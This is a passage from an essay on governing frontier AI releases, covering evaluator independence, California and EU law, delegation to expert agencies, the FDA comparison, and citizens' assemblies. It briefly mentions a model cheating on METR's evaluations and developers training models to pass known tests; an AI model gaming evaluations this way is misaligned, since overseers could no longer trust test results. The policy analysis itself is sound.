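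Some evaluators are contractors, and their contracts with developers can limit what they test and publish. METR is a non-profit that publishes its findings, but it also relies on developers. OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test models before release, and companies give it computing credits for its tests (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

Governments also employ evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models, but neither is a regulator. According to Hatheway, CAISI works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It does not need to sell its services to them, but a developer that disliked its conclusions could presumably stop cooperating.

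In May 2026 the White House was considering a plan for officials to examine new models before release, possibly without the power to block them. Hatheway objects that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. This is a little too strong, because a public warning can deter customers or persuade a legislature to act. But that may happen too late for the people the model endangers, and a warning that only the developer reads may have no effect.

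### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators who want to test a company's next model have a reason not to annoy the company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's new register of AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what they leave out of their reports as a result. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

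Soft pressure can influence a finding without making anyone lie. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed enormously because each treated cheating differently. An evaluator with such a choice could pick the method her client would prefer and defend it honestly. Readers would have trouble detecting this unless she also published the alternatives.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. An invented example shows how much damage such shopping can do even if every evaluator is honest. Three evaluators test a model. Each has a 70 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one, and their errors are independent.

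| Rule | Chance of a warning about a dangerous model | Chance of a warning about a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes only the most favourable report | 34% | 0.1% |
| Two warnings out of three count as a warning | 78% | 3% |
| Any one warning counts as a warning | 97% | 27% |

If a developer has three reports on a dangerous model and can choose which to publish, at least one will contain no warning about two-thirds of the time. Making the developer publish all three solves that problem, but somebody must then decide how many warnings should stop a release. The right number depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model compared with blocking a safe one.

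The figures would also be much worse if the evaluators made the same mistakes. In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, the political theorists Holst and Molander point out that agreement among experts is worth little unless they have investigated independently. If three teams all ran a test supplied by the developer, they could easily all miss the same problems.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. They urged developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. These are good proposals, but a developer could still publicise the most favourable report unless the other groups were free to publish theirs.

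Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. No evaluator would then owe her fee to the company she was testing. She would still need the company to give her access, so pooled funding works better alongside a legal right to it. A public authority could also choose which evaluator tests which model. That would stop developers from shopping around, but evaluators might then worry about offending the authority, which would be a problem under a government that wanted models released quickly.

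### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers often complain that their access to a model is late and brief. An embedded evaluator, who works in the developer's offices and can follow a model through its training, would remedy this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

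California took up the same idea within days. In an order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on whether to require frontier developers to host an independent organisation to carry out regular audits in their labs, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026). An evaluator whose presence is required by law is in a much stronger position than one who is there by invitation, because the company cannot simply ask her to leave.

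In *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, the political theorist Moore (2020) describes experts as having divided loyalties, because they answer both to other experts and to whoever employs or hosts them. An evaluator who works inside a company might come to share its staff's assumptions about which risks are realistic, just through daily contact with them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

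Access alone does not give an embedded evaluator power over releases. She may learn about a danger weeks earlier than an outside tester would, which gives more time to respond, but the company's leaders still decide whether to go ahead.

### Three routes to a binding decision

A finding can become binding because a company has promised to act on it, because a law requires an audit or certificate before release, or because a public authority takes advice and then decides. These routes differ in who decides and in what others can do about the decision.

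| Route | Who decides | Who can challenge the decision | Who can remove the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The developer's leaders | Its board | Its board or owners |
| Audit or certificate required by law | The law sets the condition, and the auditor judges whether the model meets it | Usually the developer, before a regulator or court | Whoever licenses auditors |
| Public authority, after advice | The authority | The developer, and other affected people if the law lets them | The government or legislature, under the law that created the authority |

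Company promises are the quickest to set up and the easiest to abandon. Anthropic's pledge to pause shows what can happen to them when circumstances change.

A certificate gives an evaluator's report much more force, though the evaluator knows no more than before. A British mechanic who inspects a car for its annual test must fail it if the tread on its tyres is less than 1.6 millimetres deep, and the owner generally may not then drive it on the road. The mechanic only checks the tread against the limit that the law sets. If the law required only "safe tyres", he would have to choose the limit himself, and his preferences about risk would bind every driver who came to him.

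A public authority can consider things that an evaluator did not study, such as what hospitals would lose if a model were delayed. It can also reject the evaluator's advice. The authority is therefore easier to hold responsible, because it cannot claim that a test result forced its decision.

Appeals tend to favour developers on both legal routes. A developer that fails an audit knows about it, has lawyers, and has a lot to gain from challenging the result. People who may be harmed by a wrongly approved model probably don't know the audit took place. Unless the law lets an official or an independent group appeal on their behalf, a regulator that fears appeals will have more reason to avoid wrongly refusing a model than wrongly approving one.

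### What the new laws decide

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach of SB 53, California's main law on frontier models, as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they claim. One of the report's authors, Tino Cuéllar, is chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, one of the companies the law governs. The report's reason for trusting companies is that they hold much of the relevant expertise. Their expertise is a good reason to let them propose methods, but, as with developers' own frameworks, it does not show that they should decide how much risk is acceptable.

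Under SB 53, catastrophic outcomes include incidents involving 50 or more deaths, or more than $1 billion of theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But the law sets no threshold for how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to withhold a model. Two developers could both comply even if one accepted a risk of 1 in 100 and the other only 1 in 100,000.

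Jefferson Public Radio describes Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as similar to SB 53. They may therefore also let developers choose the level at which a model is too dangerous.

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on checking AI developers. SB 813 establishes independent verification organisations to assess models, and Gizmodo reports that it also creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law sets a deployment threshold. A State Senate press release from Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary. Governor Newsom says in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that the new organisations will review models and "make recommendations".

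California has therefore begun to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to commission an independent audit every year, according to the California Legislature's summary, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Regulating auditors first has some merit, since a compulsory audit is of little use if there are too few competent auditors. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

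Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine developers that refuse, though they can challenge the fines in the EU's courts. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond.

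The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models have extra duties to assess and reduce risks, but may still release them. The threshold does not settle whether a particular risk is too great. The developer judges that first, and the Commission can then dispute its judgement.

| Law | What it fixes | Who chooses the level of risk that stops a release |
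|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Which outcomes count as catastrophic | The developer |
| California, SB 813 | A framework for verification organisations | Nobody, since its standards are voluntary |
| California, AB 1405 | A register and standards for auditors | Nobody, since it only covers auditors |
| EU AI Act | Which models bring extra duties | The developer, subject to the Commission |

### California's proposals of November 2026

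Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on strengthening the law. The state's Government Operations Agency delivered them in November after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies the regulation of AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

The agency also proposed compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the baseline standards into tests and send the state their full findings. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or technical skill, and that the advisers also suggested the state consider having officials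 assign auditors to companies. The agency wanted developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and wanted the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by the Anadolu news agency, says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger, and lift the order when the danger had passed. The developer would have to obey at once but could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it.

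Shutting down a model before hearing the developer's appeal is unfair to the developer if the model turns out to be safe, and a few days' interruption could be very expensive for its customers. But in a real emergency, hearing the appeal first is worse, because a court can lift a mistaken order but cannot undo a catastrophe. The agency also proposed a duty to investigate after every shutdown, which should make officials somewhat more careful.

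The proposed power has a clear purpose and clear limits but no numerical threshold, so officials would have to decide what counts as compelling evidence and how serious a risk must be to justify using it. This is probably unavoidable for an emergency power, since nobody can list every emergency in advance. The baseline standards matter more, because they would apply every day and the state would have time to debate them. If they required only "adequate" safety, the verification organisations would end up defining adequacy whenever they designed a test.

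The agency confined its report to catastrophic risks, leaving out harms such as job losses, discrimination and threats to children's mental health. Coauthors told CalMatters that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. They may well be right, but choosing where to begin was a judgement about which harms matter most. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

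### Experts under a mandate

A legislature can't test models itself, so if it wants an effective deployment threshold, it has to empower an expert body to apply the threshold and perhaps to set part of it. On the mandate view described earlier, that body's right to bind developers would come from the legislature, not from the body's own expertise.

Moore calls this arrangement representative expertise, in which experts exercise limited, delegated powers under the supervision of elected representatives. Citizens need only tell their representatives what troubles them and vote accordingly, without understanding how a test works. The representatives, who usually aren't experts either, must question the experts and judge their answers.

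Holst and Molander describe the difficulty of controlling experts as a principal–agent problem. Someone who hires a builder to repair a roof she cannot inspect has the same problem. She lacks the builder's skill, so she can't easily tell whether he has used it well. A mandate therefore needs conditions that help people who lack the experts' knowledge control how the experts use it.

If an agency's purpose is stated, other people can notice when its experts go beyond it. An agency with the power to block models that help people make weapons could not use that power to block a model because it disliked the model's political opinions. If the agency publishes its reasons, other specialists can look for mistakes. Review by a court or another body gives people a remedy for those mistakes, and a legislature with the power to remove the agency's members or change its mandate can respond if the agency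 keeps making them.

Holst and Molander suggest more detailed ways of holding experts to account. Some govern how experts behave, for example by requiring them to use scientific methods where available, publish their background material, and step aside if they have a stake in the result. Others make experts defend their conclusions to their peers, to specialists in other fields, and to officials and legislators. Requiring experts to say what they do not know is particularly useful. Holst and Molander also recommend diverse teams, because people working alone tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think. A biologist who expects a model to fail at laboratory work may stop testing it too early, while a colleague who expects it to succeed will probably keep trying.

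The European Commission already has many rules like these for the experts who advise it. Experts must set out their evidence and any remaining uncertainty, and the Commission can exclude them from a meeting over a conflict of interest. Its departments are supposed to look for advisers outside their usual contacts. Holst and Molander take this as a sign that their proposals are feasible. The existence of these rules is only weak evidence that the proposals work, since an organisation can ignore its own rules.

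Publishing everything is not always wise. Moore warns that experts who know laypeople are watching may do what looks appropriate instead of what works. Publishing AI evaluations carries two further risks. A developer who knows a test's details can train a model to pass it, and an attacker can learn from a description of how a model helped with a weapon. An agency could publish its reasons in general terms and let a second team of evaluators see the details.

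Supervision can also become a formality. The political scientist Robert Dahl feared that legislatures had handed so much to experts that the experts had become "quasi-guardians", a milder version of Plato's philosophers. A committee that receives a 300-page evaluation the night before a vote cannot properly question it. Moore draws on Max Weber's advice that parliaments need strong sources of knowledge of their own. A small research staff who could read AI evaluations critically would cost little compared with the decisions at stake. Without one, the conditions of a mandate might have no effect in practice.

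### Approving a drug

Hatheway contrasts AI with medicines, which companies have to test under rules set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug approval is a useful comparison because it separates jobs that AI companies often combine. The company runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA's scientists check the data. For difficult cases, the agency can consult a committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency then decides whether to approve the drug, and the company may not sell it without that approval.

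The committee's vote does not bind the FDA. For example, one of two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had suggested a benefit and the other had not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked, given all the other results. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June anyway, reasoning that it removed a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

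Three committee members resigned in protest. They had good reason to be angry, but the agency had not disobeyed them, because they had no right to decide. They could fairly demand an explanation, and the agency had published its reasoning, so other scientists could challenge it. Two committees of the US House of Representatives later investigated the approval and criticised the agency's unusually close contacts with the manufacturer. The system did not prevent a very doubtful decision, but it made clear who had taken it and allowed elected representatives to investigate it.

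An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has more control over that auditor than a drug company has over the FDA. Under a law, drug companies pay the FDA fees that cover a large part of the cost of reviewing their products, and critics have long worried about the influence this may give the companies. But the FDA is a public agency, and a company cannot take its application to a friendlier one.

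The comparison is weaker in other respects. A drug has a stated use and dose, while people can use a frontier model for almost anything. Most of a drug's side effects harm patients who agreed to take it, whereas a model can endanger people who have never used it. Drug trials often take years, and a model would be obsolete by the time they finished. These differences make drug-style trials a poor template for testing models, but they do not weaken the case for separating testing, advising and deciding. The danger to non-users makes it more important that somebody outside the company decides.

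### When the mandate is vague

US law requires drugs to be safe and effective, but nearly every effective drug harms some patients. In practice, "safe" means that the benefits justify the harm, and the FDA decides whether they do. By giving the agency this seemingly technical task, the legislature has also given it a value judgement to make.

The most serious objection to governing AI by mandate is that a mandate can be too vague to limit the agency. A law that told an agency to block "unreasonably dangerous" models would let it decide almost freely how much danger is reasonable. The agency would formally have a mandate, but nobody would have voted on the most important question. Legislators might prefer this, since they could take credit for the law and blame the agency for unpopular decisions. Courts could do little, because a judge can hardly rule that an agency has exceeded a purpose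 with no clear limits.

Holst and Molander use the example of a rule about a toxic substance to show how many value judgements an apparently technical mandate can contain. Somebody has to decide whether to count only economic costs or also who suffers the exposure, which measures of health to use, and how much environmental damage to accept for economic reasons. But Holst and Molander think measuring the effects is a fairly technical job once somebody has settled the values and standards.

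This suggests that legislators should settle as many of these questions as they can before they delegate. A law on AI could name the harms that matter and set the highest acceptable probability of each, as the law on tyres sets a minimum tread depth. The agency would work out which test results correspond to that probability, and evaluators would run the tests. Developers could challenge the agency's calculations without reopening the value judgement, and voters who thought the limit too strict or too lax would know to blame the legislators.

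Having a legislature set a precise limit raises two difficulties. Estimates for rare catastrophes are so uncertain that an agency could justify almost any result by choosing convenient assumptions, so the limit might only look like democratic control. Exact rules also go out of date. METR's usual measurement worked reasonably well on earlier models, but within a few months it was unreliable for GPT-5.6 Sol. A legislature that had written that measurement into law would have needed to amend the law almost at once.

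A legislature could handle the second difficulty by putting its value judgements in the law and leaving the choice of tests to the agency. The first is harder. When nobody can estimate a probability with any confidence, the agency will have to use its own judgement about danger, and the best remedy may be to make it say so. It could publish the assumptions behind each threshold and the trade-off they imply, such as treating a wrongful release as 99 times as bad as a wrongful delay. The legislature could then approve or reject that ratio. If the law made the agency's mandate expire every few years, the legislature would have to reconsider its decision.

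When a legislature doesn't overrule an agency, its silence sometimes means consent, but it may also be deadlocked or busy, or not know what the agency has assumed. A defender of vague mandates could say that the power to overrule the agency already gives the legislature control, so its silence means consent. This defence is much stronger when the agency has to report its value judgements openly than when legislators would have to find them in the appendix to a technical standard.

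### Expert review

The political theorist Hardoš (2014), in his dissertation *'Expert Review'*, suggests thinking of experts as somewhat like constitutional judges. In many democracies, judges can strike down a law passed by elected representatives if it violates the constitution. Supporters argue that this power is compatible with self-government because the judges apply a standard that does not depend on what the majority wants. Hardoš thinks scientific findings can work in a similar way, since a parliament cannot make a toxic chemical harmless by voting.

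He thinks that experts' studies and credentials should be open to inspection, and that the public should have some chance to influence which questions experts investigate. Under these conditions, he argues, experts can constrain what a democracy does without ruling it. He also notes that judges usually act after a decision, while experts contribute throughout and may end a debate before anyone votes. This makes openness more important for experts, since it is easier to notice a court striking down a law than an adviser removing an option.

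A weakness of the comparison is that judges get their power from a constitution, a political document that people adopted and can amend, whereas facts don't give anyone power. Letting a panel of scientists strike down laws simply because it understood the evidence would repeat the expert/boss fallacy. Expert review therefore needs a mandate just as much as an agency does.

The scope of the reviewers' veto would also matter a great deal. Caplan's economists would have vetoed laws as "uneconomical", a verdict that combines a prediction about a law's effects with a judgement about which effects are worth having. A panel with narrower powers could review only the factual claims behind a decision. If a minister approved a model because it "gives no help to people making weapons", and good tests showed that it did help them, the panel could suspend the approval and return it to her with an explanation.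 She could then withdraw the approval, produce better evidence, or approve the model again on different grounds.

Hardoš does not work out such a procedure, and he admits that how to institutionalise experts' responsiveness to the public remains an open question. But a limited power to return decisions would suit his argument. It would also give some practical effect to Peter's claim that a government loses legitimacy when it ignores available expertise, without letting experts impose their own policy.

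Critics of judicial review complain that judges often decide moral questions while claiming only to interpret a text, and reviewers of facts would face the same temptation. A panel that disliked a release could describe weak evidence as strong, or call modest help "substantial". Letting the minister seek a second opinion from different experts would help, as would requiring the panel to publish any dissent among its members. The minister whose decisions the panel reviews should also not have the power to appoint it.

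If the minister admitted that the model helped people make weapons, but approved it because she thought the medical benefits were worth the danger, even an honest panel would have nothing to object to, because her facts would be correct. Her opponents would have to argue that her priorities were wrong, or that she had no right to accept so large a risk to other people.

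## What the public can decide, and by what procedure

A minister who approves a dangerous AI model for its medical benefits decides, for everyone it might endanger, which harms matter most, how much risk to accept for which benefits, and who should bear that risk. She also assumes that she is the right person to decide. People with no training in AI could answer all of these questions themselves, though they would need to learn some facts first.

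| Question | What people need to learn first | What they then have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms matter most? | What each harm would involve, and whether a model could contribute to it | How to rank harms of very different kinds |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Rough estimates of the risk and the benefit, and how uncertain they are | How much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful delay |
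| Who should bear the risk? | Which groups a release would endanger and which it would help | Whether that is fair |
| Who should decide? | What each candidate knows, and what it could gain | Whom to give the power, and on what conditions |

The question about acceptable risk probably takes the most preparation. Someone choosing between a limit of 5 per cent and one of 1 per cent has to understand small probabilities, which many people find hard. She also needs a clear description of what a dangerous release could do and what people would lose through a delay. But she doesn't need to know how to test a model, just as Mrs Montgomery could have weighed the risks of childbirth without knowing how to perform a caesarean.

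The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that ordinary citizens are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether officials acted properly, but that specialists should diagnose technical incidents.

The public's list of harms may be longer than the experts' list. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 81 per cent worried a great deal about malicious uses such as hacking, 63 per cent about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, 59 per cent about job losses and 50 per cent about biased decisions. California's advisers left the last two out of their November report. This doesn't prove that the advisers were wrong, because someone can worry about job losses without wanting them to stop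 a release, but it does suggest that somebody should have asked the public.

### What the Cumbrian farmers knew

People outside a profession sometimes know facts that the experts need. The best-known example comes from Brian Wynne, a British sociologist who interviewed Cumbrian sheep farmers about their dealings with government scientists after the Chernobyl disaster.

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills. In June, the government banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering their sheep and told them to expect the ban to last about three weeks. That forecast depended on the mistaken assumption about clay soils described earlier. The government soon extended the ban indefinitely, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

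The farmers knew much more about hill sheep than the scientists did. The scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers knew there wasn't enough valley grass, and that using it up would cause trouble later in the year.

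Many of the farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and they suspected that some of the caesium had been there since then. Scientists confidently blamed Chernobyl, but later accepted that much of it had come from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

Wynne's study is good evidence that people can know things about their own work and surroundings that experts don't, but it doesn't show that lay people are usually right when they disagree with experts. The farmers couldn't have measured how caesium behaves in peat, and scientists had to do more research to correct the forecast.

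The lesson for AI is similarly limited. A hospital clerk may know which security checks her colleagues skip when they are busy, and so how easily a convincing fake message would fool them. That would help an evaluator estimate how much damage a model could do. But the clerk wouldn't learn from her work whether the model can help someone design a virus. The Cumbrian case is therefore a better argument for consulting people whose work a model would affect than for consulting the public at large.

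### Elections, consultations and polls

Elections give the public the most power. Parties publish their plans, voters choose representatives, and the representatives pass laws that developers must obey. Legislators can also delegate some rulemaking to an agency.

But each voter has only one vote to cover every issue. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the voter backlash that gave the Democrats control of Congress in the US elections of November 2026. Even if he is right, nobody can tell from the result whether voters would accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe or only a 0.1 per cent risk. The new Congress also can't simply do what its voters want, because overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which Wiblin thinks would be hard to reach for a strong AI law.

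In a consultation, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and considers them before deciding. This lets people raise problems the agency has missed. Workshop participants did something similar when they helped persuade Raman and colleagues to add large-scale discrimination to their list of harms. In the United States, a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important comments, so the agency must respond to those comments but need not agree with them. Commenters are mostly people with the time and money to take part, which favors a developer with a legal department over a hospital clerk.

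An opinion poll corrects for this by questioning a sample that resembles the population. It has no legal force, and respondents usually answer within seconds, without hearing any evidence. Polls are best at measuring broad attitudes, and in 2026 American attitudes to AI regulation were fairly clear. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in May, 40 per cent considered it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent considered it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a Carnegie Endowment survey that spring, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, as Jefferson Public Radio reports.

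Americans are much less sure that anyone will regulate AI well. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked US adults how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Two-thirds (67 per cent) had little or no confidence in the government, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies. Companies did slightly better, but the results can't be compared closely because the first question was about effectiveness and the second was about responsibility. Someone could doubt the government's competence while trusting its honesty, yet lack confidence in companies because they might use their skill selfishly.

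### Trusting experts and authorising them

Americans seem to trust independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI safeguards, according to a survey cited in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026). Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 72 per cent of respondents said independent experts should conduct safety tests and evaluations.

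If most people trust experts more than politicians, perhaps the public has already authorised the experts to decide. That authorisation would justify expert rule much better than the experts' claim to know best, because it would come from the public.

But people can trust experts without giving them a mandate, just as a patient can trust her surgeon completely without having agreed to the operation. A mandate needs a stated purpose and a way to revoke it, and a poll provides neither. Gallup's question was also about who should run the tests, so someone could agree with the 72 per cent and still want elected politicians to decide what happens to a model that fails. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,690 US adults that asked separately who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and whom people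 trusted more to determine whether a model was safe.

In the Swiss survey, people gave quite different answers when asked how far they trusted various organisations "to develop and use AI responsibly" and when asked who should bear "the primary responsibility for the governance of AI and its impacts".

| | High trust to develop and use AI responsibly | Should bear primary responsibility for governing AI |
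|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 57% | no figure |
| Swiss government or authorities | 42% | 31% |
| Independent oversight bodies, such as expert committees | no figure | 17% |
| European Union | 27% | 8% |
| International organisations | 27% | 7% |
| Technology companies | 10% | 6% |
| Don't know | no figure | 27% |

Respondents trusted universities most, but they put the government first for responsibility, well ahead of independent bodies. They apparently saw no contradiction between trusting researchers and wanting someone else to govern. The evidence is modest because only about 10 per cent of the people invited took part, and those who answer a letter about a university's project may like universities more than most people do.

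Trust can also change quickly. In 2024, 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI. By 2026, after the presidency had changed hands, the share had risen to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it had fallen from 70 to 61 per cent. If an institution's authority depended on these numbers, it could gain or lose the right to give orders after each election.

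People who trust experts could authorise them by acting on that trust. If a country held a referendum on letting an independent panel set deployment thresholds for five years, and voters approved, the panel would have a mandate. Its right to decide would come from the vote, though trust would explain why people voted for it. A legislature could also grant this authority by passing a law, and widespread trust in experts would be a good reason to pass it.

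### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject. Organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing material, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. The participants don't have to agree on anything, and the main result is how their opinions changed.

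Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, describes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* how Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised online discussions about harassment in virtual reality in 2022, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Two later forums, on AI chatbots, each had more than 1,000 participants. Landemore takes these forums as proof that deliberation can work at this scale. The discussions may have worked, but Meta remained free to ignore the results.

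A citizens' assembly goes further by asking its members to write recommendations together. The Swiss survey was also the first stage of an assembly, held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

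The weights mattered because the volunteers weren't typical. Of everyone who answered the survey, 44 per cent had a university-level education, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final group. The 40 members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. They then chose five main issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, and help for people changing careers.

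A university centre had organised the assembly, and no public body had promised to adopt any of these proposals. In their opening message, the members could only hope that the proposals would be "well received". The 40 members agreed on priorities in four days, but they did not set a deployment threshold or say how much risk a new model may pose, which would have been much harder.

Other assemblies on AI have also been mainly advisory. A jury of 24 people met in Ireland in late 2024 and recommended strong laws on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In June 2026, members of an assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave the president of the state parliament their recommendations, including a chatbot for questions about long-term care. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*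 (2026) describes the assembly as the state's first.

Assemblies can have much more influence when a government plans for it. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion made recommendations that led to referendums, in which voters decided to change the constitution (Fortune, 2023). An Irish parliamentary committee has also recommended an assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

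Lotteries are good at reflecting the general population, but they usually miss people with rare knowledge. If one person in 1,000 were a hill farmer, an assembly of 100 chosen by lottery would have no hill farmers about 90 per cent of the time. Organisers who want hill farmers' knowledge have to invite them as witnesses.

### The public that helped write a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. Such a constitution sets out the values and rules that a developer trains its model to follow. Participants voted on short statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a model on them, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI.

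Landemore reports that in some areas the resulting model gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's own constitution. She concludes that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single experiment, and less bias on a test doesn't show that the public's principles were better overall.

The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company later added one principle from it, about respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which Landemore says a small internal team wrote with input from the model and a few outside experts. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls such exercises "market research", because companies decide whether and how to use the answers. The article also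 objects that nobody asked the participants whether to build the technology at all. That criticism is fair if the exercise is judged as democracy, but less so if it is judged as research, since Anthropic was testing whether the method worked.

### Frazier's council

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes giving ordinary people more control over AI constitutions. His "People's AI Constitution Council" would have 100 members, chosen by lot from across the United States for two-year terms. They would first spend three months learning about AI. Frontier developers and research organisations could submit constitutions, as could any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would analyse the submissions and check them for serious risks, and the council would then select three.

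A developer that wanted to sell a model to the federal government would have to train it on one of the three approved constitutions. Other models could follow any constitution, but Frazier expects few developers to turn down federal contracts and thinks private customers may come to prefer the approved constitutions too. After two years, a new council could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

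Using contracts also has a legal advantage. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) warn that regulating the contents of these documents raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. A government generally has more freedom to choose what it buys than to tell companies what their products may say.

The council would have real power, but only to choose among options determined by CAISI and the people who submit constitutions, much as a patient chooses among the treatments a doctor mentions. The public's right to submit its own constitutions helps, though a company with millions of users could collect 100,000 signatures far more easily than a group of volunteers could.

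Frazier's proposal also concerns how a model should behave, not whether a developer may release it. A model with an excellent constitution could still be dangerous if attackers stole and retrained it. But a similar council could select a deployment threshold. It might choose among limits of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, after learning that these imply a wrongful release is 9, 99 or 999 times as bad as a wrongful delay. Choosing among clearly explained options seems much more realistic for 100 people than devising a threshold from scratch.

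### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A national council can't do much about AI developers in other countries. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, therefore propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. Similarly, each developer might prefer a shared slowdown to a race but keep racing because it expects its rivals to. The United States and China have the same problem with each other.

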